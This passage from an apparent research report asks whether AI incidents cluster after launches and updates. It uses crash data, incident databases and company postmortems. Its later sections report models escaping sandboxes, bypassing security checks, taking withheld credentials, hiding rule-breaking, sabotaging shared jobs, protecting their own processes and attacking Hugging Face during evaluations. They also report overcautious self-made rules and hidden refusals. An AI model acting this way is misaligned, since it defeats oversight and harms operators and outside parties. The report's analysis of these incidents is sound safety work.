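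Records of how often cars leave autonomous mode cover more companies but are hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues found the falling rates at Cruise and Pony AI in such records. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) found that human test drivers initiated 86% of exits from autonomous mode in California in 2022 and 2023, sometimes only out of caution. A falling rate could therefore mean that the cars had improved or that the drivers had come to trust them. Researchers usually can't tell which, because companies gave distinct descriptions of what happened in only 4% of the reports.

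These figures suggest that a driverless service can get safer as it grows and can enter new cities without a large, lasting rise in injury crashes. None of them separates miles driven soon after a software update from other miles, so they cannot show whether risk jumps briefly after each update.

### The Cruise collision

In October 2023, a pedestrian became stuck under a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which had expanded its service some weeks earlier. According to *Tracking critical infrastructure AI incidents*, the car stopped briefly but then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise didn't initially tell California regulators about the dragging. When the omission became known, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit.

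The timing fits the claim about early risk, but an expansion also adds miles. A larger fleet encounters a rare situation sooner, even if its risk per mile is the same, just as a busy chatbot does compared with a little-used tool.

Cruise also had problems before the expansion. Transportation Trades Department's *Sample of Incidents Involving Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2023), a list by a group of transport unions, includes a Cruise car that blocked a fire engine in April 2023. In August, at least six Cruise cars stopped near a music festival and caused a traffic jam, which the company blamed on poor wireless connections due to the crowd. The list can't show whether such events became more frequent per mile, because an organisation with an interest in the matter selected them from news reports.

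A case like this is more useful for understanding how harm can occur. Pulling over after a collision is presumably sensible in most crashes, but it was dangerous in this one because a person was under the car. The software probably behaved this way before the expansion. If so, Cruise had been operating with the fault for some time without encountering the rare situation that would expose it. Driving more miles made that situation more likely to occur, but its likelihood would also have grown over time without the expansion.

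The collision also revealed a weakness in official records, which depend on what companies tell the authorities. A company has the strongest reason to leave something out when it wants to keep expanding. For a while, the regulators knew about the collision but not about much of what made it an AI incident.

### Incident databases

Databases built from news reports cover far more kinds of AI system than crash records do. Abraham and colleagues tested how well one of them, the AI Incident Database, tracks events. California requires companies testing driverless cars to report every collision within ten days, so the researchers compared the database with these more complete reports for 2019 to early 2025. They assigned each month to one of six phases, such as rapid expansion or a stable high level, separately for each source.

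The sources agreed on the phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} \approx 0.062$$

Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 54% of months, so those months were classed as "No Evidenced Occurrence". No month was in that phase according to the official reports, so agreement couldn't exceed 46%. In the remaining months, the sources gave the same phase about a third of the time, compared with roughly a fifth expected by chance. This agreement is a little better than the kappa suggests, but still far too poor to identify an early peak.

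Late reporting explains only a little of the mismatch. Incidents with driverless cars were reported after an average delay of 170 days, but shifting one series relative to the other by up to six months never produced a significant correlation. A larger problem is that the database misses many incidents. It had at most 4 in any month, compared with up to 22 collisions in the official reports.

The researchers also looked for dates when the number of incidents changed abruptly. They found five in the official reports and three in the database, but only two matched. One of the changes missing from the database was in August 2023. Abraham and colleagues connect it with Cruise's suspension, but Cruise expanded in August and was not suspended until October. Since these are incident counts, more miles driven could explain the change. Still, anyone relying on the database would have missed a change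 that occurred when the claim about early risk predicts one.

People who know the industry can learn more from the same database. Abraham and colleagues read the individual reports and identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. But they interpreted these events by assuming that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. That may be reasonable for a broad history of the industry, but their analysis can't show whether updates raise risk, because they assumed that updates mostly don't.

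The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify incidents from the same database. It sorts their timing only into before and after deployment, with 2% before, so an incident on launch day gets the same label as one five years later. To test early risk, researchers would have to add the dates of each system's launch and last modification, which news reports often don't mention. They would also have to decide what to count, since there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

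About half of the incidents in the database involve intentional harm, and time since launch may affect these differently. Abraham and colleagues also analysed 296 incidents involving deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio made with AI. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of the tools, they found that incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of the data. The adjustment is crude because it estimates availability from the number of users who had bookmarked the software on the website GitHub. But a lasting rise makes sense for tools that anyone can copy, because people who misuse them get better with practice and nobody can recall software that thousands of anonymous people already have. A company can, by comparison, repair or withdraw a driverless taxi after a bad launch.

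## Case reports of public launches and updates

Companies that withdraw a bad launch or update sometimes publish an account of what went wrong. The best accounts include when the company made the change, noticed the problem and fixed it, details that incident databases mostly lack. But the companies decide what to disclose.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year when an update made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user said on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medication, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy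 in GPT‑4o*.

The episode lasted about five days:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began rolling out the update, and it finished on Friday.
- Over the weekend, staff monitored early usage and feedback. By Sunday it was clear to them that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted.
- Late on Sunday night, they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm.
- On Monday 28 April, they began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

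The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Many of these had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, but its early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. During training, the model learns to produce answers that score well on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

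A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while each new signal gives the flattering answer 0.4 points more. With $k$ new signals, the flattering answer's advantage is

$$\Delta = 0.4k - 1$$

This is −0.6 with one new signal, −0.2 with two and +0.2 with three. The model still learns to be candid if engineers test each signal separately, but it learns to flatter if they add all three.

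OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Its researchers were already working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the new version.

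That test had much the same weakness as the training, because people who enjoy flattery will probably give it a thumbs-up in both. A larger test would only have measured their approval more precisely. An answer that pleases someone today may also do harm if they rely on similar answers for months. OpenAI later said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no one explicitly flagged in the hands-on tests. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test scores and positive user feedback, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

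Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also added sycophancy tests, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned an opt-in test phase for some releases. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

An update in October 2026 followed the last of these promises. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Luna in the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October and replaced it on 29 October with a version that gave shorter, less flattering answers. Infobae reports that OpenAI disclosed the same day that the new version made more factual errors on all six of its measures. The score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and the score on a harder set fell from 27.2 to 22.8. The new version still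 made fewer factual errors than the model from August.

In this case, the tests found the problem and the company released the update anyway. It may have accepted the extra errors in exchange for less flattery. But those errors won't disappear as the version gets older, so they don't fit the idea of a temporary early peak. Even if staff watch closely for the first month, the error rate can be the same in the second.

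### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. It had two well-known failures in 2025, and xAI blamed both on changes to its instructions or the code around them.

xAI said someone changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make it give a particular response on a political topic, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. For a few hours that day, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One, from a baseball podcast, was about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

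xAI reversed the change and said that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It promised to publish the system prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. A prompt is a particularly easy part of an AI system to change, since one new sentence can affect every reply without any retraining.

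The July failure began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when an update to the code surrounding Grok unexpectedly restored old instructions to match the tone and context of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without any prompting. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that staff noticed the problem the next morning and that the update was live for 16 hours before they disabled the chatbot. Staff identified the instructions responsible through experiments that included removing lines from the prompt.

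An instruction to match the tone of a conversation might work well with friendly posts, so a test without extremist posts could easily have missed the danger. As at Knight Capital, part of the fault existed before the update that activated it. The round-the-clock monitoring promised in May didn't stop the update from running overnight.

The timing makes the cause harder to identify from outside. xAI had released a new version of Grok on 4 July, only three days before the code change. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked whether testing before the May and July updates had given any warning. xAI blamed the code change alone. It may be right, but to check whether the new release made the problem worse, outsiders would need to run the old instructions on both the 4 July version and an earlier one.

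### Faults that Anthropic took weeks to identify

Grok's July posts were hard to miss. A fault that makes only some answers slightly worse is much harder to notice. In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three such faults at once in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

- From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how engineers distributed traffic sent many more requests to these servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September.
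- On 25 August, a wrong configuration began to cause odd output, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious errors in computer code. Engineers reversed it on 2 September.
- On 25 or 26 August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration. Engineers reversed the change for the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

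Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. For example, if users complain about 5% of normal answers and 50% of answers from the wrong servers, sending 0.8% of requests to those servers raises the overall complaint rate only to about 5.4%, while sending 16% raises it to 12.2%. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with a change that seemed routine.

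About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Their next messages were then likely to go to the same place, so some people had repeated problems while others saw nothing wrong.

Anthropic normally tried changes on a small group first and ran benchmark tests. The tests didn't detect the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Even after engineers found the faults, they didn't know how far the problems extended. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes a 9 September notice that said the compiler problem lasted from 26 August to 5 September and listed two affected models. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the list.

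Claude Code had another series of problems in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three separate changes in the product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long delays sometimes made the program seem frozen. Users soon complained that it was less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change for them on 7 April.
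- On 26 March, it introduced a feature that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made earlier choices. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to keep messages short. Broader tests later found a 3% drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

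Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning setting. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results on most tasks, with much shorter delays. Anthropic told users about the change, but it wrongly expected them to prefer the shorter delays. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find.

The reasoning bug was accidental and got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one suppressed the bug in most sessions. Internal use is less likely to catch bugs when staff are effectively using a different product from the public. Anthropic responded partly by having more staff use exactly the public version.

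The timing of the length limit could also have misled people looking for the cause of worse code. Anthropic introduced the limit on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, but the limit also affected the older Opus 4.6. A user who switched models that day and got worse code could reasonably have blamed the new model, even though the length limit in the prompt was at least partly responsible.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on the complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic explained them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms depended on when people used the product and which features they relied on. When faults overlap like this, repairing one doesn't end the complaints, so engineers can wrongly conclude that the repair has failed.

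In November 2026, some users accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging their work, particularly AI research, though this dispute had no clear starting date. РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports that Anthropic spokesman Edwin Arbus denied this and said Claude sometimes became too attached to rules it had made up during long tasks. He said other models, including Opus 5.5, behaved the same way. The article also cites the objection that questioning Claude about a failed session proves little, because it nearly always apologises, even when its decision was right.

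The newest version may still have made the problem worse. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the model Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-complexity sessions on open-ended research tasks. In coding tests, it left work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium and difficult sessions, compared with 4% for the earlier Fable 5.1. These tests suggest a real fault but don't show that it caused the users' complaints. If the explanation about self-made rules is right, the problem is also partly unrelated to any recent update.

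### Launches that went wrong within days

Microsoft's Bing chatbot is an early example of trouble at launch. Microsoft opened it to a limited group on 7 February 2023, and within about a week users had published conversations in which it insulted, threatened or declared its love for them. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the chatbot, and on 17 February it limited sessions to five questions. The limited launch revealed that people would use the chatbot for long conversations, but users also made many of its failures public.

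Meta's Instagram feature worked as intended, but people objected to its design. On 7 July 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that let people tag someone else's public Instagram account and create pictures based on its photos. Account owners had to opt out if they didn't want this. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* describes criticism from users, an actor and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. Meta withdrew the tagging option on 10 July, as a note in its *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) confirms. The image generator remained available, according to SAN's *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature*.

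Each person's privacy risk was probably no higher on the first day than on the third. The incidents fell within three days of launch because the feature wasn't available afterwards. This is another example of the mixture effect, which occurs here because companies remove bad products from the group.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted the model's help with some tasks in advanced AI development without telling the affected users. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* reports that the restrictions affected about 0.03% of traffic. After two days, Anthropic began showing a message when it blocked such a request, and it later called the hidden restrictions a mistake. They may have made later suspicions of sabotage more plausible to users.

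### Problems that surfaced later

Some of Anthropic's problems in 2025 began soon after an update, but the compiler fault behind them was months older. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable word sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. The following August, they corrected what they thought was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. It had unintentionally been hiding the compiler fault, which then began to affect users.

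Harm can also take months to become public. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026, probably from severe seizures. *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026) reports that Wan's parents sued OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT guided her in stopping her seizure medication too quickly and encouraged her not to tell her doctor. These allegations don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death.

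If the claims are true, more than eight months passed between the death and the public report, and the version of ChatGPT she had used might no longer have existed by then. Her lawyers blame a race to release products, but the dates of her conversations and of the last update before them would be needed to determine whether this was an early failure. The Reddit post about stopping medication became part of a public controversy within days because it appeared while many other users were complaining about the same update.

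Criticism of a design can also arrive late. Google switched on its Gemini chatbot for many American school pupils in August 2026, then announced about three months later that it would turn the chatbot off unless a school chose to use it. Mint's *Schools are in control, Gemini and Search off by default* describes earlier resistance from parents and school districts. The controversy grew after a newspaper reported that schools rejecting AI might also lose access to Google search. Attention therefore does not always peak at launch, though objections to a default setting are weaker evidence of harm than an injury or a wrongful decision.

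### Time from change to correction

Both periods in the table start at the launch or change unless otherwise noted. For deliberate choices, detection means the first known public objection or the company's own finding.

| Case | Launch or change | Time to detection | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's long conversations | 7 February 2023 | About a week | 10 days |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 3 days | 3 days for the prompt change, 5 for the full rollback |
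| Grok's political instruction | 14 May 2025 | Same day | A few hours, judging by its replies |
| Grok's old instructions | 7 July 2025 | By the next morning | 16 hours |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | About 3 to 4 weeks | 30 days |
| Claude's corrupted text | 25 August 2025 | Within 8 days | 8 days |
| Claude's compiler fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Within 10 days | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
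| Claude Code's lower reasoning setting | 4 March 2026 | Soon after the change | 34 days |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | More than a week | 15 days |
| Claude Code's length limit | 16 April 2026 | Within 4 days | 4 days |
| Fable 5's hidden restrictions | June 2026 | Known to Anthropic at launch | 2 days |
| Meta's Instagram feature | 7 July 2026 | 1 day | 3 days |
| Gemini's default setting in schools | August 2026 | By September | About 3 months until Google announced a change |
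| GPT-6 Luna's factual errors | 29 October 2026 | By the day of release | Still in use on 2 November |
| Alleged advice to Bowen Wan | Unknown | Public more than 8 months after her death | Unknown |

Corrections came fastest after offensive public posts, while the slowest technical corrections involved answers that were worse for some users. An ordinary outage can be much easier to detect. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that requests to the model began returning errors on 27 November 2026, and that engineers deployed a fix within about six minutes of announcing the problem.

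A long-lasting fault doesn't necessarily affect more requests than a brief one. At 0.8% of traffic, the 24 days before Anthropic's routing problem grew worse were equivalent to about 4.6 hours in which every Sonnet 4 request went to the wrong server:

$$0.008 \times 24 \times 24 \approx 4.6\ \text{hours}$$

If the share stayed between 0.8% and 16% for the last six days, those days added the equivalent of 1 to 23 hours. They could therefore account for most of the affected requests, even though they were only a fifth of the total period.

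Most of the corrected failures, including Grok's hateful replies and GPT-4o's sycophancy, ended because someone changed the system again, not because users adapted or time passed. The risk from faults like these lasts until the developer finds and reverses the change that caused them, which took 16 hours for one bad update and 34 days for another.

### What published cases leave out

Launches and updates that cause no trouble rarely get a postmortem, so these cases can't show how often a change fails. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Even if only one of the five caused serious problems and all five had the same chance of doing so, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 0.5% to 72%.

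Launches also attract attention that later use does not. OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) is dated 8 July, one day after Meta launched its feature. A smaller company could have kept a similar feature for months without appearing in an international monitor. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) adds an AI feature in Google Earth that lasted one day. It also says Meta's feature lasted a week, although Meta's own dates give three days, so even highly publicised cases need checking.

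Some early complaints don't point to an incident. In November 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of paying users a version of ChatGPT that merged its chat and work modes, ahead of a wider release planned for December. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* reports that some of them objected that the chatbot had lost its personality. That may be a serious disappointment, but it doesn't fit the definition of harm used for injuries, hateful posts or privacy violations. If every complaint counted as an incident, popular products would look dangerous whenever their design changed.

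Companies that explain their mistakes in detail contribute more cases to the table. Anthropic accounts for seven of the 15 rows, largely because it published two postmortems that each described three separate faults. A competitor with the same problems might have issued one vague apology or said nothing, so the number of rows is a poor measure of how reliable a company's products are.

Postmortems also tend to favour recent changes as the explanation, because an investigation can end once engineers reverse an update and see the problem disappear. A fault that has always existed, or that grows slowly as usage changes, gives them no obvious date to investigate and no earlier version to restore. The cases are strong evidence that particular changes caused particular failures, but not that changes raise the incident rate in general.

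## Case reports of a new model's first use inside its developer

A developer's staff have often been working with a new AI model for weeks before the public can use it. They connect it to internal code and computing systems and give it long tasks while they are still learning how it behaves. If risk is highest during first use, some of the worst incidents may happen before launch, when customers and journalists can't see them.

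According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff got access to the first early version on 24 February 2026. That was six weeks before the company published the card and offered the model to a small number of outside partners. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how staff used the model for research, model training, security work and safeguards, in some cases without frequent human involvement. The model couldn't manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic considered in its risk assessment. Few customers would give an unfamiliar model that much access, so a fault could do more damage inside the developer than in an ordinary chat, even though far fewer people use the model there.

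### A 24-hour test before internal use

With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff start using a version as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that the company added another step, because it was worried about damage to its own systems. For 24 hours, only a small test group could use the model, and other staff couldn't run it in agent tools such as Claude Code. Specialists in alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and security carried out roughly a dozen quick checks at the same time. These included:

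- an automated audit, in which another model puts the new one through simulated situations, and a second version of the audit in which researchers suppressed the new model's awareness that it might be in a test
- tests of whether it could evade safeguards, and whether it was deliberately doing badly in tests of dangerous abilities
- a measurement of how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning
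- a replay of a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents
- a review of its recent behaviour in training
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team combined the results into one recommendation, and research leaders reviewed it before they lifted the block.

The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful aims that the model pursues consistently. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. However, the testers found some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It sometimes claimed to have finished steps it hadn't done, and it sometimes submitted proofs it knew were incorrect. The testers recommended going ahead.

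Anthropic later acknowledged that the test had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. It gives three reasons. The automated auditor has trouble simulating very long work sessions, and testers need a great many such sessions to find rare behaviour. Because only a small group used the model, it was exposed to less variety than it would be across the whole company. The 24-hour limit also encouraged people to look for the most blatant failures.

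A longer test would help with the time limit, but much less with the lack of variety. Staff had written the replayed prompts for other models, so those prompts probably also lacked the harder work that people gave Mythos Preview once they saw what it could do.

### What staff use of Mythos Preview revealed

Anthropic observed "a few dozen significant incidents" during internal use of a new model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a particular evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it put internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. Several times it obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it. In a few cases, it broke a rule and then tried to hide having done so.

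In one of the best-known incidents, a simulated user in a test told an early version of the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, but it also posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. If so, the 24-hour test gave the correct result about the model's goals, but several of its checks were designed to detect hostility or deception, and the danger came mostly from reckless persistence.

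The published frequencies use several denominators:

| Behaviour | Frequency | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around network restrictions during training | About 0.05% | Training episodes |
| Succeeding in this | About 0.01% | Training episodes |
| Trying to get around restrictions in internal use | Below 0.01% | Completions |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Below 0.01% | Completions |
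| Clear dishonesty | Below 0.0002% | Completions |
| Putting confidential information where outsiders could reach it | Below 0.0002% | Completions |
| Breaking a rule and trying to hide it | Below 0.001% | Interactions in internal testing |
| Clear cover-ups found by automated monitoring | Below 0.0001% | Claude Code transcripts |

A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can require hundreds of them. If each completion had a 0.01% chance of containing an attempt to get around a restriction, the chance for a task with 300 completions would be

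$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{300} \approx 3\%$$

The real attempts were probably concentrated in fewer tasks. They were most common when the model lacked the access it needed, or when an outage or a bug stopped it from finishing. The risk would then be lower than this figure for an ordinary task and higher for one that the model couldn't complete by permitted means. The rates also include only what the monitoring detected.

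According to Anthropic, even early versions of Mythos Preview were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it replaced, but they were more capable, and staff used them for more. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Staff gave Mythos Preview more access and checked on it less often because it seemed so reliable. Trust based on a good record can therefore increase the possible damage within weeks of a model's first use.

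Nearly all the incidents, including all the most severe ones, involved earlier versions. Anthropic changed the training several times in response and has not seen the same kind of severe misbehaviour in the final version, though that version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. This looks like reliability growth, but the final version may also have had less use when Anthropic wrote the card. Without usage figures for each version, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from training.

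While developing the model, Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't consider them a significant safety risk for this model, but said the same standard of work wouldn't be good enough for more capable ones.

Outside partners who tried the model on a small scale reported no serious incidents of this kind. This is weak evidence that the model behaved better there, because Anthropic can see much less of what happens in other organisations.

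### OpenAI's paused internal deployment

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how the company gave some staff monitored access to the model, then withdrew that access after the model behaved in ways that the pre-deployment tests hadn't covered.

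In one case, staff asked the new model to improve on a public benchmark for training a small language model and to post the results only on the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions told participants to submit their results to a public website. The new model spent an hour finding a way past restrictions that should have blocked outside access, then followed the benchmark's instructions instead of the staff's. Earlier models had given up when they reached these restrictions.

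OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the new method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The disclosure did no obvious harm and even helped other people's research, but a rollback couldn't have made the method private again. The same mistake with a customer's data would have been much more serious.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to an evaluation. When a security check blocked it, it found a way around the check and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI's existing controls mostly evaluated one action at a time, so they could approve each step in a sequence that no one would have approved as a whole.

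After pausing access, OpenAI made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can stop it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

If the monitor stops a task by mistake, the user can let the model continue. As with permission requests, users may come to approve this without much thought.

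Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. One of these was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out and had no effect. The low rating makes sense if severity means the damage done, but less so if it means the damage the same command could do on a more important machine.

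The replay also used known failures, some of which had probably guided the design of the safeguards, so it couldn't show how well the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure.

OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published its account, and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since. How reassuring this is depends on how often such events happened before the pause. If the rate had stayed at an average of one a week, the chance of three weeks without any would be $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. At one every four weeks, it would be $e^{-0.75}$, or about 47%. OpenAI doesn't give a rate for either period. It has also continued to adjust the safeguards to interrupt people less, so the system in use kept changing during those weeks.

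### Comparing successive models

Anthropic promised to repeat the 24-hour test for future models, with rehearsals and more checks inside the tools that staff use. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 have no separate section on the test, unlike the April card, but Anthropic may still have run it.

Some of Anthropic's other tests did become more realistic. For Mythos 5, the automated audit could run on real, isolated computers with copies of the company's own code. Some scenarios continued sessions from actual use in which a model had behaved destructively or recklessly. This addresses the difficulty of simulating long work sessions, at least for types of failure Anthropic has already seen.

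Anthropic found that Mythos 5 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during internal use. It judged that this happened about as often as with Mythos Preview, and it found a comparable rate for Opus 5. Mythos 5 also treated instructions as giving it more permission than they did, again in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Several agents that accidentally shared a workspace shut down each other's processes and tried to protect their own.

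Similar rates in three successive models would fit the change reading, in which each new model brings back roughly the same risk whatever the developer has learned. The figures are too coarse to establish that the rates were similar, since 0.009% and 0.001% both count as "less than 0.01%" although one is nine times the other. The monitored traffic also included some evaluations, and the mix of evaluations and ordinary work may have differed between models.

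The figures also don't show whether a model becomes safer with time. Each covers a whole period of internal use, so it could hide an early peak, just as Waymo's cumulative crash rates could. Weekly figures for a single version would show whether there was one. Anthropic may be able to calculate them because it monitors most of its internal traffic, but developers replace versions so quickly that few versions would have many months of data.

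All of this evidence comes from two companies reporting on a handful of their own models. The companies decide what to monitor, which incidents count as significant and which to describe. As an unusual check on its own candour, Anthropic has given a Claude model access to many internal discussions and asked it whether a draft of the alignment section is fair. According to the review for the Opus 5 card, the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later withdrew them, and Anthropic then made revisions. According to the review for the Mythos 5 card, the section didn't cover every problem that staff had found and fixed during development. Those problems matter most for a claim about early risk. Anthropic considered both reviews broadly reasonable, but they weren't independent, because Anthropic made the model that wrote them.

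### Harm from agents still under evaluation

An agent can harm outsiders even before staff start using it for ordinary work. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which tests advanced models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored their work.

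Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published its account of the paused model the same day. It said there had been no serious circumvention since access was restored, but that statement covered only the model's internal use, not agents in evaluations.

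Anthropic had comparable incidents. At the end of July, it disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, the news agency Anadolu reported. When it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

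These incidents make it harder to say when a system's early period begins. Evaluations are meant to reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone depends on a system, but an agent that can reach the internet can act on real computers during the test. Delaying the release or restricting staff access wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the agents attacked it while they were being evaluated.

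## Releasing a system in stages

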